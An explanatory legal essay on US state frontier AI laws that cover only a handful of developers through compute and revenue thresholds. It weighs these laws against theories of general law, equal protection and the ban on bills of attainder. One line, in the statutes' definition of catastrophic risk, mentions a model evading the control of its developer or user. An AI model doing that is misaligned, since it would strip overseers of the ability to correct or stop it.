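# AI Rules That Bind Only a Few Firms: Generality, Equal Protection, Attainder and the Design of Thresholds

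## Which AI rules bind only a handful of firms?

Frontier AI laws regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence models and the companies that train them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act has rules for the largest models, and the US federal government has a pending bill and an executive order. The three state laws define the developers they cover by how much computing power those developers have used and how much revenue they take in, without naming any company. Only a few companies in the world fit the definitions.

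Legal thought has long distinguished general laws, which apply to everyone who meets a description, from special laws, which are made for particular persons or firms, either by name or by a description built to fit only them. The state AI laws fit this distinction awkwardly because they are worded generally, yet on the day of the vote a legislator could have named most of the firms they would bind.

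### Named rules, narrow rules and designations

A named rule identifies the regulated firm by name. In 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which names ByteDance and TikTok in its definition of the apps it restricts, so TikTok's name would stay in the text even if its size or conduct changed.

A narrow rule uses general terms but in practice binds only a few firms. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the leading example in AI. Its full duties apply to any developer that has trained a large enough model and earned enough revenue the year before. Companies can therefore enter the group from one year to the next, or drop out if their revenue falls.

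A designation is an official decision that a rule covers a particular firm or model. For instance, in September 2023 the European Commission designated six companies, including Apple and Alphabet, as "gatekeepers" with special obligations under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

In practice, these rules differ in who picks the firm and when. Legislators pick it when they write a named rule, while an official picks it later in a designation. In a narrow rule, legislators set a numerical threshold without openly picking any firm, though they may know which firms exceed it.

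### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

All three state laws set their first threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a one followed by 26 zeros. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number a developer uses to train a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill, mistakenly describes this total as a rate "per second" at one point. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 such chips running together at full speed would take under twelve days. The committee explained that AI has advanced mostly by putting more resources into training, so the leading models at any moment are generally the ones trained with the most compute.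 A developer also knows its planned compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the finished model will do. People disagree about how well training compute tracks danger.

### The three state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, and it would have required safety protocols, outside audits and a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to its narrowness. He wrote that a law focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Yet on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, summarised as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The main change from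 SB 1047 is that the duties are lighter, and the committee called them "very light-touch". Legislators also responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, so those duties reach fewer firms than they would have under earlier drafts.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text. The original used a test based on a developer's compute spending, which, according to the National Law Review, was to be replaced by one based on revenue. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois came third with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes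 it as modelled in significant part on the other two laws.

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two tiers, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315.

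The revenue test counts all of a firm's income, not just income from AI, so an old and profitable company that trains its first frontier model owes the full duties at once. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large group is therefore tested on the group's revenue, but a rich minority investor's revenue does not count.

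The laws also share a target, which they call catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
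- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The table compares what each state requires. The Illinois entries on penalties and the public list come from the engrossed bill, the version that passed its first chamber.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
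|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Further duties of a large frontier developer | Published safety framework; public summaries of risk assessments; regular summaries to the state on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
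| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Public list of covered firms | None | Firms that have filed | Firms that have filed |
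| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The firms themselves decide much of the substance of these duties. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, from the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the dangers of using a model inside the company. No state prescribes what the firm must conclude on these topics, but once the framework is public, the firm can face a penalty for failing to follow it. Firms may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor with no financial tie to the firm must also report each year on whether the firm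 has complied, and the firm must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The penalties apply to fewer firms than the duties do. In California and New York, and in the Illinois engrossed bill, every frontier developer must report incidents and avoid false statements, but only a *large* frontier developer can face a civil penalty for breaking those rules. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have legal duties but face no state fine for breaking most of them, though in California its employees could still sue over retaliation against whistleblowers. The $500 million revenue threshold therefore matters more than the compute threshold to whether these laws single firms out, because it determines who can be fined.

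New York's act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models, and it exempts one research consortium, Empire AI, by name. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a condition that any widely sold model meets.

Other rules use different triggers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, coverage depends on how much a developer spends. Executive Order 14409 lets federal officials decide coverage case by case.

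### Which firms do the state laws cover?

SB 53 does not create a register of the firms it covers, and California's yearly report on safety incidents must be anonymous and aggregated. Each firm decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the Attorney General can sue to challenge that decision.

New York's regulator must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a statement on file, and failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement gives the firm's addresses and owners, and a privately held firm must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The state's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes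 the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois requires a similar filing from 1 January 2027.

Until those lists appear, every count is an outside estimate. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimates five to eight firms and names five. It also says that no model had yet crossed 10^26 FLOP, which seems inconsistent with that count. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, lists models above that threshold, including xAI's Grok 3 from February 2025.

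Epoch AI's count is the better guide. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the lack of an announced figure above 10^26 shows very little. The trend favours Epoch AI too: the California committee, citing the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, expected some models to use roughly 100 times as much compute by 2026 as in 2023. The wording of the laws also makes the dispute less important than it looks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can pass the line after its first training run has ended. In California and New York a developer comes in as soon as it starts training a model on which it *intends* to use that much compute. (The Illinois definition leaves out the words about intention.)

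OpenAI and Anthropic are the firms most likely to be bound. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names both as examples, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' page about the new law mentions ChatGPT and Claude. Google, counting all of Alphabet's revenue, and xAI are very probably bound too. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models, but it uses the term loosely for advanced models in general, so the list is no evidence that DeepSeek meets either statutory threshold. Whether any other firm is bound depends on compute figures that companies do not publish. A fair estimate for December 2026 is five to eight firms, and New York's list should soon provide a check on it.

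### What sponsors and governors said about the target

Supporters have been open about aiming these laws at a few firms. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability", the Daily Herald reported. Hochul spoke of "holding the biggest developers accountable" in an announcement quoted by CIO Dive. In the federal debate, Representative Franklin has used the phrase "handful of companies".

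Such remarks can matter in court as evidence of purpose. A challenger who argues that a neutral description is a disguised list of names is likely to cite a sponsor's speech. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), a case on bills of attainder (statutes that punish identifiable persons without a trial), the US Supreme Court considered, among other things, whether the legislative record showed an intent to punish. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a free speech case, the Court relied partly on Vermont's legislative findings to conclude that the state had aimed its law at particular speakers.

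Such remarks are limited evidence of a law's purpose. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute over lawmakers' alleged motives, reasoning that one legislator's reasons for making a speech may differ from the others' reasons for voting. Judges also tend to discount remarks made after a bill has passed, and Pritzker and Hochul commented at or after signing. Their comments were fairly mild. Calling a firm one of the biggest describes it, and wanting to hold it accountable falls well short of wanting to punish it for something it did.

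Statements adopted by the whole legislature carry more weight, and the three states differ in what they adopted. One finding in California's SB 53 explains the act's narrow scope as a way to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation. New York copied many of California's findings into its amended act but left out both of these, and the Illinois act has no findings. Lawyers for those two states would have to find the reason for the $500 million threshold elsewhere.

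## Why should laws be general at all?

California's legislature said it kept SB 53 narrow to spare smaller companies. Political philosophers have long thought that lawmakers owe such a reason when a law binds only a few. They disagree about why laws should be general, though, and a rule for a handful of AI developers fares better under some of their arguments than others.

### Four arguments for general law

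In "Law", a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau (1762) describes a law as a decision that the whole people makes about the whole people. When the people decide about one member, the deciders and that member become two parties, and the decision no longer expresses a will they share. A law must therefore treat its subjects "en masse" and actions in the abstract. It may still create privileges, set up classes of citizens and state the qualifications for each class, so long as it does not name the members. It may also establish a hereditary monarchy but not choose the king.

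SB 53 passes this test because it states qualifications and names nobody. One clause of New York's act fails it because it grants a privilege by name, exempting the research consortium Empire AI. The legislature could probably have reached the same result by describing academic consortia in general.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought generality required only that there be rules. *The Morality of Law* (1964) describes a ruler, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, each of which points to a feature that laws must have (Pomona College, *Fuller on Law and Morality*, 2022). Rex first goes wrong by deciding every dispute separately, without any rules, so Fuller put generality first on his list, ahead of requirements such as clarity and advance publication. He called the whole list the "internal morality of law", which Waldron's *Positivism and Legality* (2008) takes to mean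 that these principles are both fundamental to law and inherently moral. Fuller treated the demand that laws contain no proper names separately, as a matter of fairness. On his view, a statute about one company may be unfair and still be a law.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who obey general rules are free because they are not obeying another person's will, since the lawmaker did not know whom the rules would affect. A law, he wrote, "should especially not single out any specific persons or group of persons". Frontier AI laws fit this ideal badly because their drafters knew most of the firms the laws would cover. But Hayek accepted rules for a particular class if the class is defined by a property that only some people have, and if people both inside and outside the class think the distinction is justified. He called a distinction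 that only insiders favour a privilege, and one that only outsiders favour discrimination.

Hayek's position is hard to determine. Gowder (2016), in *Strong Version of the Rule of Law*, counts four different conceptions of generality within a few pages of Hayek's book. Gowder concludes that a law's generality can't be judged from the form of its text alone and depends on whether the distinctions the law draws are relevant.

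Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court made a more practical argument in 1949, in *Railway Express Agency v. New York*. New York City had banned advertising on vehicles but exempted owners who advertised their own business. Railway Express, which sold space on its trucks to other companies, argued that the distinction had nothing to do with road safety, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions*. The Court upheld the ordinance, and Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately on equality. He argued that officials who can apply a rule to only a few people escape the "political retribution" from voters that they would face for imposing a bad rule on everyone. He therefore preferred to strike down a rule for being unequal rather than for going too far, since a city that loses on equality can still regulate if it is willing to regulate more people.

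On these arguments, generality has three purposes. It protects people from persecution and stops lawmakers from handing out favours; it lets people know in advance what the law requires; and it makes lawmakers answer to many voters. A rule can serve one of these purposes but not another.

### Persecution and favour

American legislatures have long singled people out for both punishment and favour. During the Revolution they banished Loyalists by name and even sentenced some to death, as the law professor Evan Zoldan recounts in *The Equal Protection Component of Legislative Generality* (2017). Nineteenth-century state legislators sold monopoly rights and tax breaks to wealthy constituents. Zoldan argues from this history that the US Constitution contains a general principle against laws that single people out, and that courts should enforce it in its own right. That is a stronger duty than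 Fuller's, and the Supreme Court has not accepted it. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) the Court let Congress change the law for one pending lawsuit, and Zoldan criticises the decision for that reason in *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* (2016).

General wording offers only limited protection against favouritism. A Maryland statute let carmakers sell directly to customers if they had no dealers in the state and sold only electric or other non-fossil-fuel vehicles. Lawmakers knew that only Tesla qualified. They also capped the number of licences at four so that few newcomers could use the exemption, according to Zoldan (2019), in *Legislative Design and the Controllable Costs of Special Legislation*.

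The frontier AI laws look much less like persecution than the Revolutionary statutes did. They regulate firms' future conduct and declare nobody guilty, which also matters to whether a law is a bill of attainder. Still, they come close to the kind of law that worries Zoldan, who treats statutes aimed at groups of two to five as special and leaves the upper limit open. The best estimate is that the state AI laws cover five to eight firms, so the size of the group does not settle whether they are special.

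Favour is a more realistic concern, because every threshold favours the firms just below it. Hayek's test, which requires support from both insiders and outsiders, gives a mixed result here. Anthropic, one of the few firms that SB 53 almost certainly binds, endorsed the bill before it passed, which suggests that support was not confined to outsiders. But one endorsement from such a small group is weak evidence, and a firm may welcome a duty that costs its rivals more. The test is also too strict for ordinary regulation. Factory owners seldom vote for limits on their own pollution, and on Hayek's definition a limit that only their neighbours supported would be discrimination.

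### Notice

Of the reasons for making laws general, narrow AI rules best satisfy the need for notice. Hayek wrote that a person's legal duties should depend only on circumstances that the person knows or can find out. A developer knows how much compute it has bought and how much it earned last year. It can forecast both, and it can train a smaller model to avoid being covered. Counting later fine-tuning and identifying affiliates take more work, but lawyers and accountants solve similar problems for tax returns.

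Notice is a poor argument against naming firms, though. A firm named in a statute, as ByteDance was, knows that the law applies to it, but a rival that behaves in the same way learns nothing about its own duties. Zoldan (2023) sets out arguments on both sides of whether laws for small classes are clearer in general. The notice argument counts much more heavily against officials who decide case by case without published criteria, which was Rex's first mistake.

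### Political accountability

Of the arguments for generality, Jackson's counts most against narrow AI rules. A legislator who votes to impose duties on so few companies angers few voters directly. Hayek thought the main safeguard against oppressive rules was that lawmakers must live under them too, but legislators are unlikely to train frontier models and so become subject to these rules.

The history of SB 53 shows a further problem. Opposition led legislators to raise the bill's revenue threshold, which shrank the regulated group. Firms that leave the group have less reason to care whether the remaining duties are sensible, so the few still covered have fewer allies. Jackson, by contrast, wanted officials to have to justify a rule to everyone it might reasonably cover.

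Jackson's argument has two limits here. First, he accepted rules that bind only some people if the distinction had a reasonable relation to the rule's object. He accepted New York's distinction because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling advertising space to others. Second, large AI companies are hardly the powerless minority that his argument protects best. They can pay for lobbyists and lawsuits, and their customers vote. How much influence they have over the thresholds is a separate empirical question.

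Courts sometimes give small groups a right to be heard in place of political power. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it refused a hearing to property owners who objected to a tax increase across the whole city. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it. If so, people too few to have that power have a better claim to a hearing.

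Waldron observes that legal philosophers tend to stress formal features such as general norms, but people who call for the rule of law around the world often have other features in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* therefore includes procedural principles alongside the formal ones. The state AI laws do reasonably well on procedure. California's Attorney General must go to court to collect a penalty, so a firm can argue before a judge that it falls outside the definition or broke no duty. But it gets no individual hearing on whether the threshold was a good idea.

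### The case for treating a few firms differently

Generality can itself cause unfairness. Aristotle saw that a general law sometimes gives a bad result in a case its makers did not foresee, and he called the remedy equity. Blackhawk (2020) argues in *Equity Outside the Courts* that for much of American history legislatures and agencies, rather than judges, have provided most equity by adding exceptions to general laws and making them more specific. The $500 million threshold can be seen as equity of this kind, since it would hardly be fair to make a ten-person start-up publish the same safety framework as Google.

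Almost every law draws distinctions, and many of them depend on size. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on job discrimination, applies only to employers with at least 15 workers. The Family and Medical Leave Act generally requires private employers to grant leave only if they have at least 50. Both laws still cover very large numbers of employers, so they are an imperfect precedent for laws that cover fewer than ten. A closer precedent is the general formula the Federal Reserve uses to decide which banks are so large and interconnected that they need extra capital. Eight American banking groups have met its criteria.

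Sometimes a class has only one member for good reason. In 1974 Congress passed a law that named Richard Nixon and put his presidential papers and tapes in government custody. The Supreme Court upheld it, calling Nixon "a legitimate class of one". Other recent presidents' papers were already in presidential libraries, but Nixon had made an agreement that would have allowed his tapes to be destroyed.

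Zoldan also accepts that special laws can be worthwhile, for example when they address a matter of public concern or help people with little political power. He proposes that legislatures limit the harms of such laws with procedural requirements, such as a supermajority, public notice or an official statement of the law's purpose. Of the three state AI laws, only California's includes a statement explaining its narrow scope.

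### Relevant descriptions and open classes

A workable test for narrow rules is that the description of the regulated group should fit the reason for the rule, and the group should be able to gain and lose members over time. A group that can do so is an open class, while a group whose membership past facts have permanently fixed is a closed class.

Nineteenth-century Kansas provides an example of each. In 1862 its legislature passed a law for cities with at least 7,000 inhabitants, which then covered only Leavenworth. By 1884, the state's Supreme Court noted, the same law would have covered nine cities. In 1875 the legislature passed another law, for middle-sized cities with at least 6,000 inhabitants, but gave them only days to opt in. Topeka, Lawrence and Atchison qualified, and no other city ever could. In *City of Topeka v. Gillett* (1884), the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the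 1875 law as special even though it named no city, holding that a law's actual effect matters more than its form. The state's constitution had a clause on special laws, as many do, but the reasoning does not depend on one. A legislature that keeps a class open has to accept that its rule may one day bind firms it favors.

Courts have disagreed about how open a class must be. The Kansas judges said the 1862 law would probably have failed if no other city had been likely to reach 7,000. Missouri's Supreme Court was more lenient in 1953, when it upheld a law for cities of over 700,000 people although it was a "practical certainty" that only St. Louis would qualify while the law was in effect. In *Tillis v. City of Branson* (1997), which concerned a tourism tax that only Branson could charge, the same court explained that it looked at the kind of factor a law used, not the size of the class.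 A city's population can change, but the law also required the city to be in a county bordering Arkansas, which cannot change. Missouri has since dropped this approach for a more lenient one. The case still illustrates both parts of the test, because the law's minimum number of hotel rooms has an obvious connection with a tourism tax, while the city offered no reason for the Arkansas border requirement.

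The state AI laws would probably satisfy even the stricter Kansas approach. Developers have been using more compute every year and the threshold is fixed at 10^26 FLOP, so new firms are likely to cross it. Leaving the class is harder, because a developer that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer under California's definition, and only a fall in revenue can release it from the full duties. A law that covered only the firms that had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026 would use the same measure of risk but close the class, so a newcomer with a more dangerous model would have no duties under it.

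It is less certain that the descriptions match the reasons for the laws. Compute is a sensible choice if it indicates which models could cause a catastrophe, which is an empirical question. Revenue does not indicate how dangerous a model is, so it can be justified only as a measure of which firms can afford to comply. That justification is stronger when compliance is expensive. SB 53's duties are light, so it is harder to justify exempting a company with $400 million in revenue from them.

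## Could a rule for a few AI firms be a bill of attainder?

A law may be objectionable in principle if past events fix which firms it covers, but a federal court cannot strike it down for that reason alone. The firms have to rely on a clause of the Constitution, and the ban on bills of attainder deals most directly with singling people out. Article I applies the ban to Congress in section 9 and to the states, including California, New York and Illinois, in section 10. The ban restricts legislatures, so an executive order that names a firm raises mostly different questions.

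In England a bill of attainder was originally an act of Parliament that sentenced someone to death. Parliament passed one against the Duke of Monmouth in 1685, during his rebellion. Acts imposing lesser punishments, such as banishment or the seizure of property, were called bills of pains and penalties, and the U.S. Supreme Court reads the American ban as covering both. Legislators who pass such an act do a court's job, because they decide that a particular person is guilty and choose the punishment. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), Chief Justice Earl Warren called this "trial by legislature".

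### What a challenger must show

A challenger must show that the law singles out an identifiable person or group, which lawyers call "specificity", and punishes them without a trial. The lack of a trial seldom decides a case, since legislatures never hold trials before they pass laws.

A law can single out people or firms without naming them. In *SeaRiver Maritime v. Mineta* (2002), a case about the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*, the federal appeals court for the western states drew four questions from the Supreme Court's decisions. Does the law name anyone? Could lawmakers easily tell who was in the class when they passed it? If the law defines the class by past conduct, does that conduct serve only to designate particular persons? Can those persons undo that conduct? The last two questions distinguish an open class from a closed one.

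A law is not a bill of attainder just because it singles out a person or firm. Richard Nixon argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder against him by taking custody of his papers and no other president's. The Supreme Court replied that anyone who dislikes a law could complain that lawmakers should have defined the group more broadly. Even a law covering all presidents could be challenged because other officials also hold government papers. The Court refused to turn the clause into "a variant of the equal protection doctrine".

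Most cases therefore depend on punishment, and *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) gave courts three ways to look for it:

- The historical inquiry compares the burden with the punishments that legislatures used to impose: death, imprisonment, banishment, the punitive seizure of property and, in American practice, exclusion from particular jobs.
- The functional inquiry asks whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, can reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment.
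- The motivational inquiry searches the legislative record for an intent to punish.

Nixon lost on all three tests. The law provided for compensation if the government had taken his property, Congress wanted the tapes for the Watergate prosecutions and for history, and the committees did not condemn his conduct in their reports.

Courts do not apply the three inquiries mechanically, and each case depends on its own context, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder*. The functional inquiry usually matters most, and it is lenient toward the government. When TikTok challenged the law that named it, the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether the burden was so disproportionate that nobody could believe the stated purpose. It also said that motive could not decide a case without "unmistakable evidence" of an intent to punish.

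Challengers rarely win. The First Circuit noted in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025) that the Supreme Court has struck down only five statutes as bills of attainder. Three of them targeted Confederate sympathisers after the Civil War, and all five punished people rather than companies.

### Cases about people

In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a clause in a spending law that stopped the pay of three federal employees by name. Congress had added the clause during a wartime search for subversives in government, after a House subcommittee judged the three disloyal. Congress's lawyer defended it as an ordinary spending decision, but the Court held that it punished the men as effectively as a criminal statute would have. Withholding public money can therefore be punishment, at least when lawmakers do it because they have found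 someone guilty.

*Brown* went further, because the law in that case described its targets instead of naming them. Congress had made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to serve as a union officer, and Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman who sat on his local's executive board, was convicted under it. Congress wanted to prevent Communists from calling strikes for political ends. Warren accepted that Congress could bar anyone who did specified dangerous things from union office and let the courts decide who had done them, but it had instead declared the members of one party dangerous. *Brown* is the best precedent for an AI firm challenging such a rule, since it shows that a law can be a bill of attainder even if it identifies its targets by description and aims to prevent harm.

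In *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research Group* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a law as a bill of attainder when people can leave the class it burdens. Congress had denied federal student aid to men who failed to register for the draft. A student who had missed the deadline could still register late and get the aid, so the law did not define its class by an irreversible act. The Court also found no punishment, because the students lost only a benefit and could qualify for it again at any time.

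Lower courts have struck down a few more laws. In 1996 Congress changed the rules for child custody cases in Washington, D.C., with criteria so detailed that they fitted a single long-running dispute. The law in effect took away Eric Foretich's right to visit his daughter, after her mother had accused him of sexually abusing the child and no court had found that he had. In *Foretich v. United States* (2003), the D.C. Circuit held that the law was a bill of attainder because Congress had in effect branded him a child abuser. The court also thought the law's extreme narrowness made its stated purpose, the child's welfare, less believable.

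*Foretich* matters for AI rules because it links the two main elements of a bill of attainder, specificity and punishment. A narrow law is not automatically punitive, but its narrowness can be evidence of punishment when lawmakers cannot explain why they left everyone else out.

### Cases about companies

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects corporations. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in 2002 that it does. The D.C. Circuit has assumed so for decades without deciding, and did so again in the TikTok case even though the government argued that corporations are not protected. The First Circuit also assumed so in 2025, in a case where the government did not dispute the point. New York's RAISE Act is therefore the state AI law most clearly open to an attainder claim by a company. But even in the Second Circuit,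 a burden that would count as punishment for a person may not count as punishment for a company, because companies do not suffer exile or disgrace as people do.

The leading example of a company winning a bill of attainder challenge is *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002). In February 2000 a steam generator tube failed at Con Edison's Indian Point 2 nuclear plant, north of New York City, and the plant had to shut down. Regulators would normally have decided how much of the cost the company could pass on to its customers. Instead, the state legislature passed a statute that forbade Con Edison to recover the cost of replacement power and included a finding that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The Second Circuit struck the law down. It held that sparing customers the cost was a legitimate aim, but that this did not justify the legislature in deciding for itself who was to blame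 or in preventing regulators from determining which costs were the company's fault.

Companies have lost attainder challenges when the law restricted their future business and gave a believable reason. In two 1998 decisions, both called *BellSouth v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit upheld restrictions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lists by name the regional telephone companies that came out of the break-up of AT&T. For four years those companies could publish electronic information only through a separate business. They also could not sell long-distance service in their home regions until they had opened their local networks to competitors. The Bell companies controlled the local lines that rivals needed, so Congress had a reason unrelated to guilt for treating them differently.

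National security has been an even stronger reason to uphold laws that single out particular firms. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company that sells antivirus software. Kaspersky argued that the law branded it disloyal. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit answered that a company's reputation is a business asset and that losing it is not like the disgrace a person feels. The court also found the ban less severe than the restrictions on the Bell companies, since Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. In *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020), a federal judge in Texas used similar reasoning to uphold a law that names the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE and keeps federal agencies, and many of their contractors, from using the two companies' equipment.

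TikTok faced a much heavier burden because it had to leave its Chinese owner or lose the American market. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the law was specific, so the attainder claim depended on whether it was a punishment. The company argued that the law amounted to confiscation and barred TikTok from its chosen trade. The court answered that ByteDance could sell TikTok and keep the proceeds, and that TikTok could return to the market once it was sold. It saw the law as a precaution against a security risk rather than punishment for past conduct. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law but considered only the free speech claim, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling on attainder still stands.

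The type of burden does not fully explain these results. TikTok's alternative to a sale was a ban on all its American business, which costs far more than Con Edison's replacement power did. The cases differ in that New York's legislature blamed Con Edison for a past accident, while Congress gave reasons about what the other companies could do in future. That distinction also has a weakness, because lawmakers who want to punish a company can usually point to something it might do in future.

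### The Planned Parenthood case

A case decided in 2025 is a closer match for a threshold than any of these, because Congress used neutral criteria that nearly all pointed to one organisation. Section 71113 of that year's budget act cut off payments for one year from Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes. It applied to any provider that met all of these conditions:

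- it was a non-profit;
- it was an "essential community provider", a status for providers that mainly serve poor or underserved patients, and worked mainly in family planning and reproductive health;
- it provided abortions, beyond a few exceptions;
- together with its affiliates, it had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in the 2023 fiscal year.

Planned Parenthood is a federation of 47 separate non-profit members. Thirty-seven of them met all the conditions, as did two organisations outside the federation, in Maine and Massachusetts. The other ten members risked losing their funding as "affiliates", a word the act did not define.

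Planned Parenthood sued on 7 July 2025, three days after the act became law. By the end of the month, Judge Indira Talwani had blocked the government from enforcing section 71113 against any Planned Parenthood member, finding that the section was likely a bill of attainder (*Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy*, 2025).

Talwani relied partly on the history of the dollar threshold. A 2017 bill would have applied to providers that received more than $350 million from Medicaid, counting affiliates together, and only Planned Parenthood met that test. Later drafts lowered the figure to $1 million and then to $800,000, which brought in two other providers that Talwani called "collateral damage". If legislators adjust a threshold until it covers the firms they have in mind, a court can treat those changes as evidence of targeting.

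On specificity, the government argued that any provider could escape the law by giving up abortions. Talwani replied that only a group Congress had already defined by past facts had that choice. No provider could change what it had received from Medicaid in 2023, and no new provider could join the group. She distinguished *Communist Party v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961), in which the Supreme Court said that nobody could complain of attainder if they could escape a law by changing their present conduct.

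She also found that the section imposed punishment. It did little for its stated purpose, because federal law already barred Medicaid from paying for most abortions and most other abortion providers kept their funding. It also threatened over a third of the federation members' combined revenue. Earlier bills had named Planned Parenthood, and one congressman had called it "Child Abuse, Incorporated" while asking Congress to cut its funding.

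The First Circuit suspended her orders in September 2025 and overturned them on 12 December. The three judges accepted that some members of Congress wanted to defund Planned Parenthood, that the law would hurt it, and that Congress could have written a law that fitted its purpose better. They still found no punishment, because the section imposed no penalty for anything Planned Parenthood's members had already done, and a member could keep its Medicaid money if it stopped providing abortions. They wrote that a call to defund an organisation is a call for future change unless it is tied to some earlier act.

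The judges did not rule on specificity, so no higher court has approved or rejected Talwani's view that the 2023 figure closed the class. Later events have weakened that view a little. Planned Parenthood's Wisconsin affiliate stopped providing abortions for about a month, then gave up its status as an essential community provider so that it could bill Medicaid again, according to ABC News' *Medicaid funding resuming for Planned Parenthood after being cut off* (2026). The affiliate could not change how much money it had received in 2023, but it could stop meeting another of the conditions, and a class is closed to exit only if every condition is permanent.

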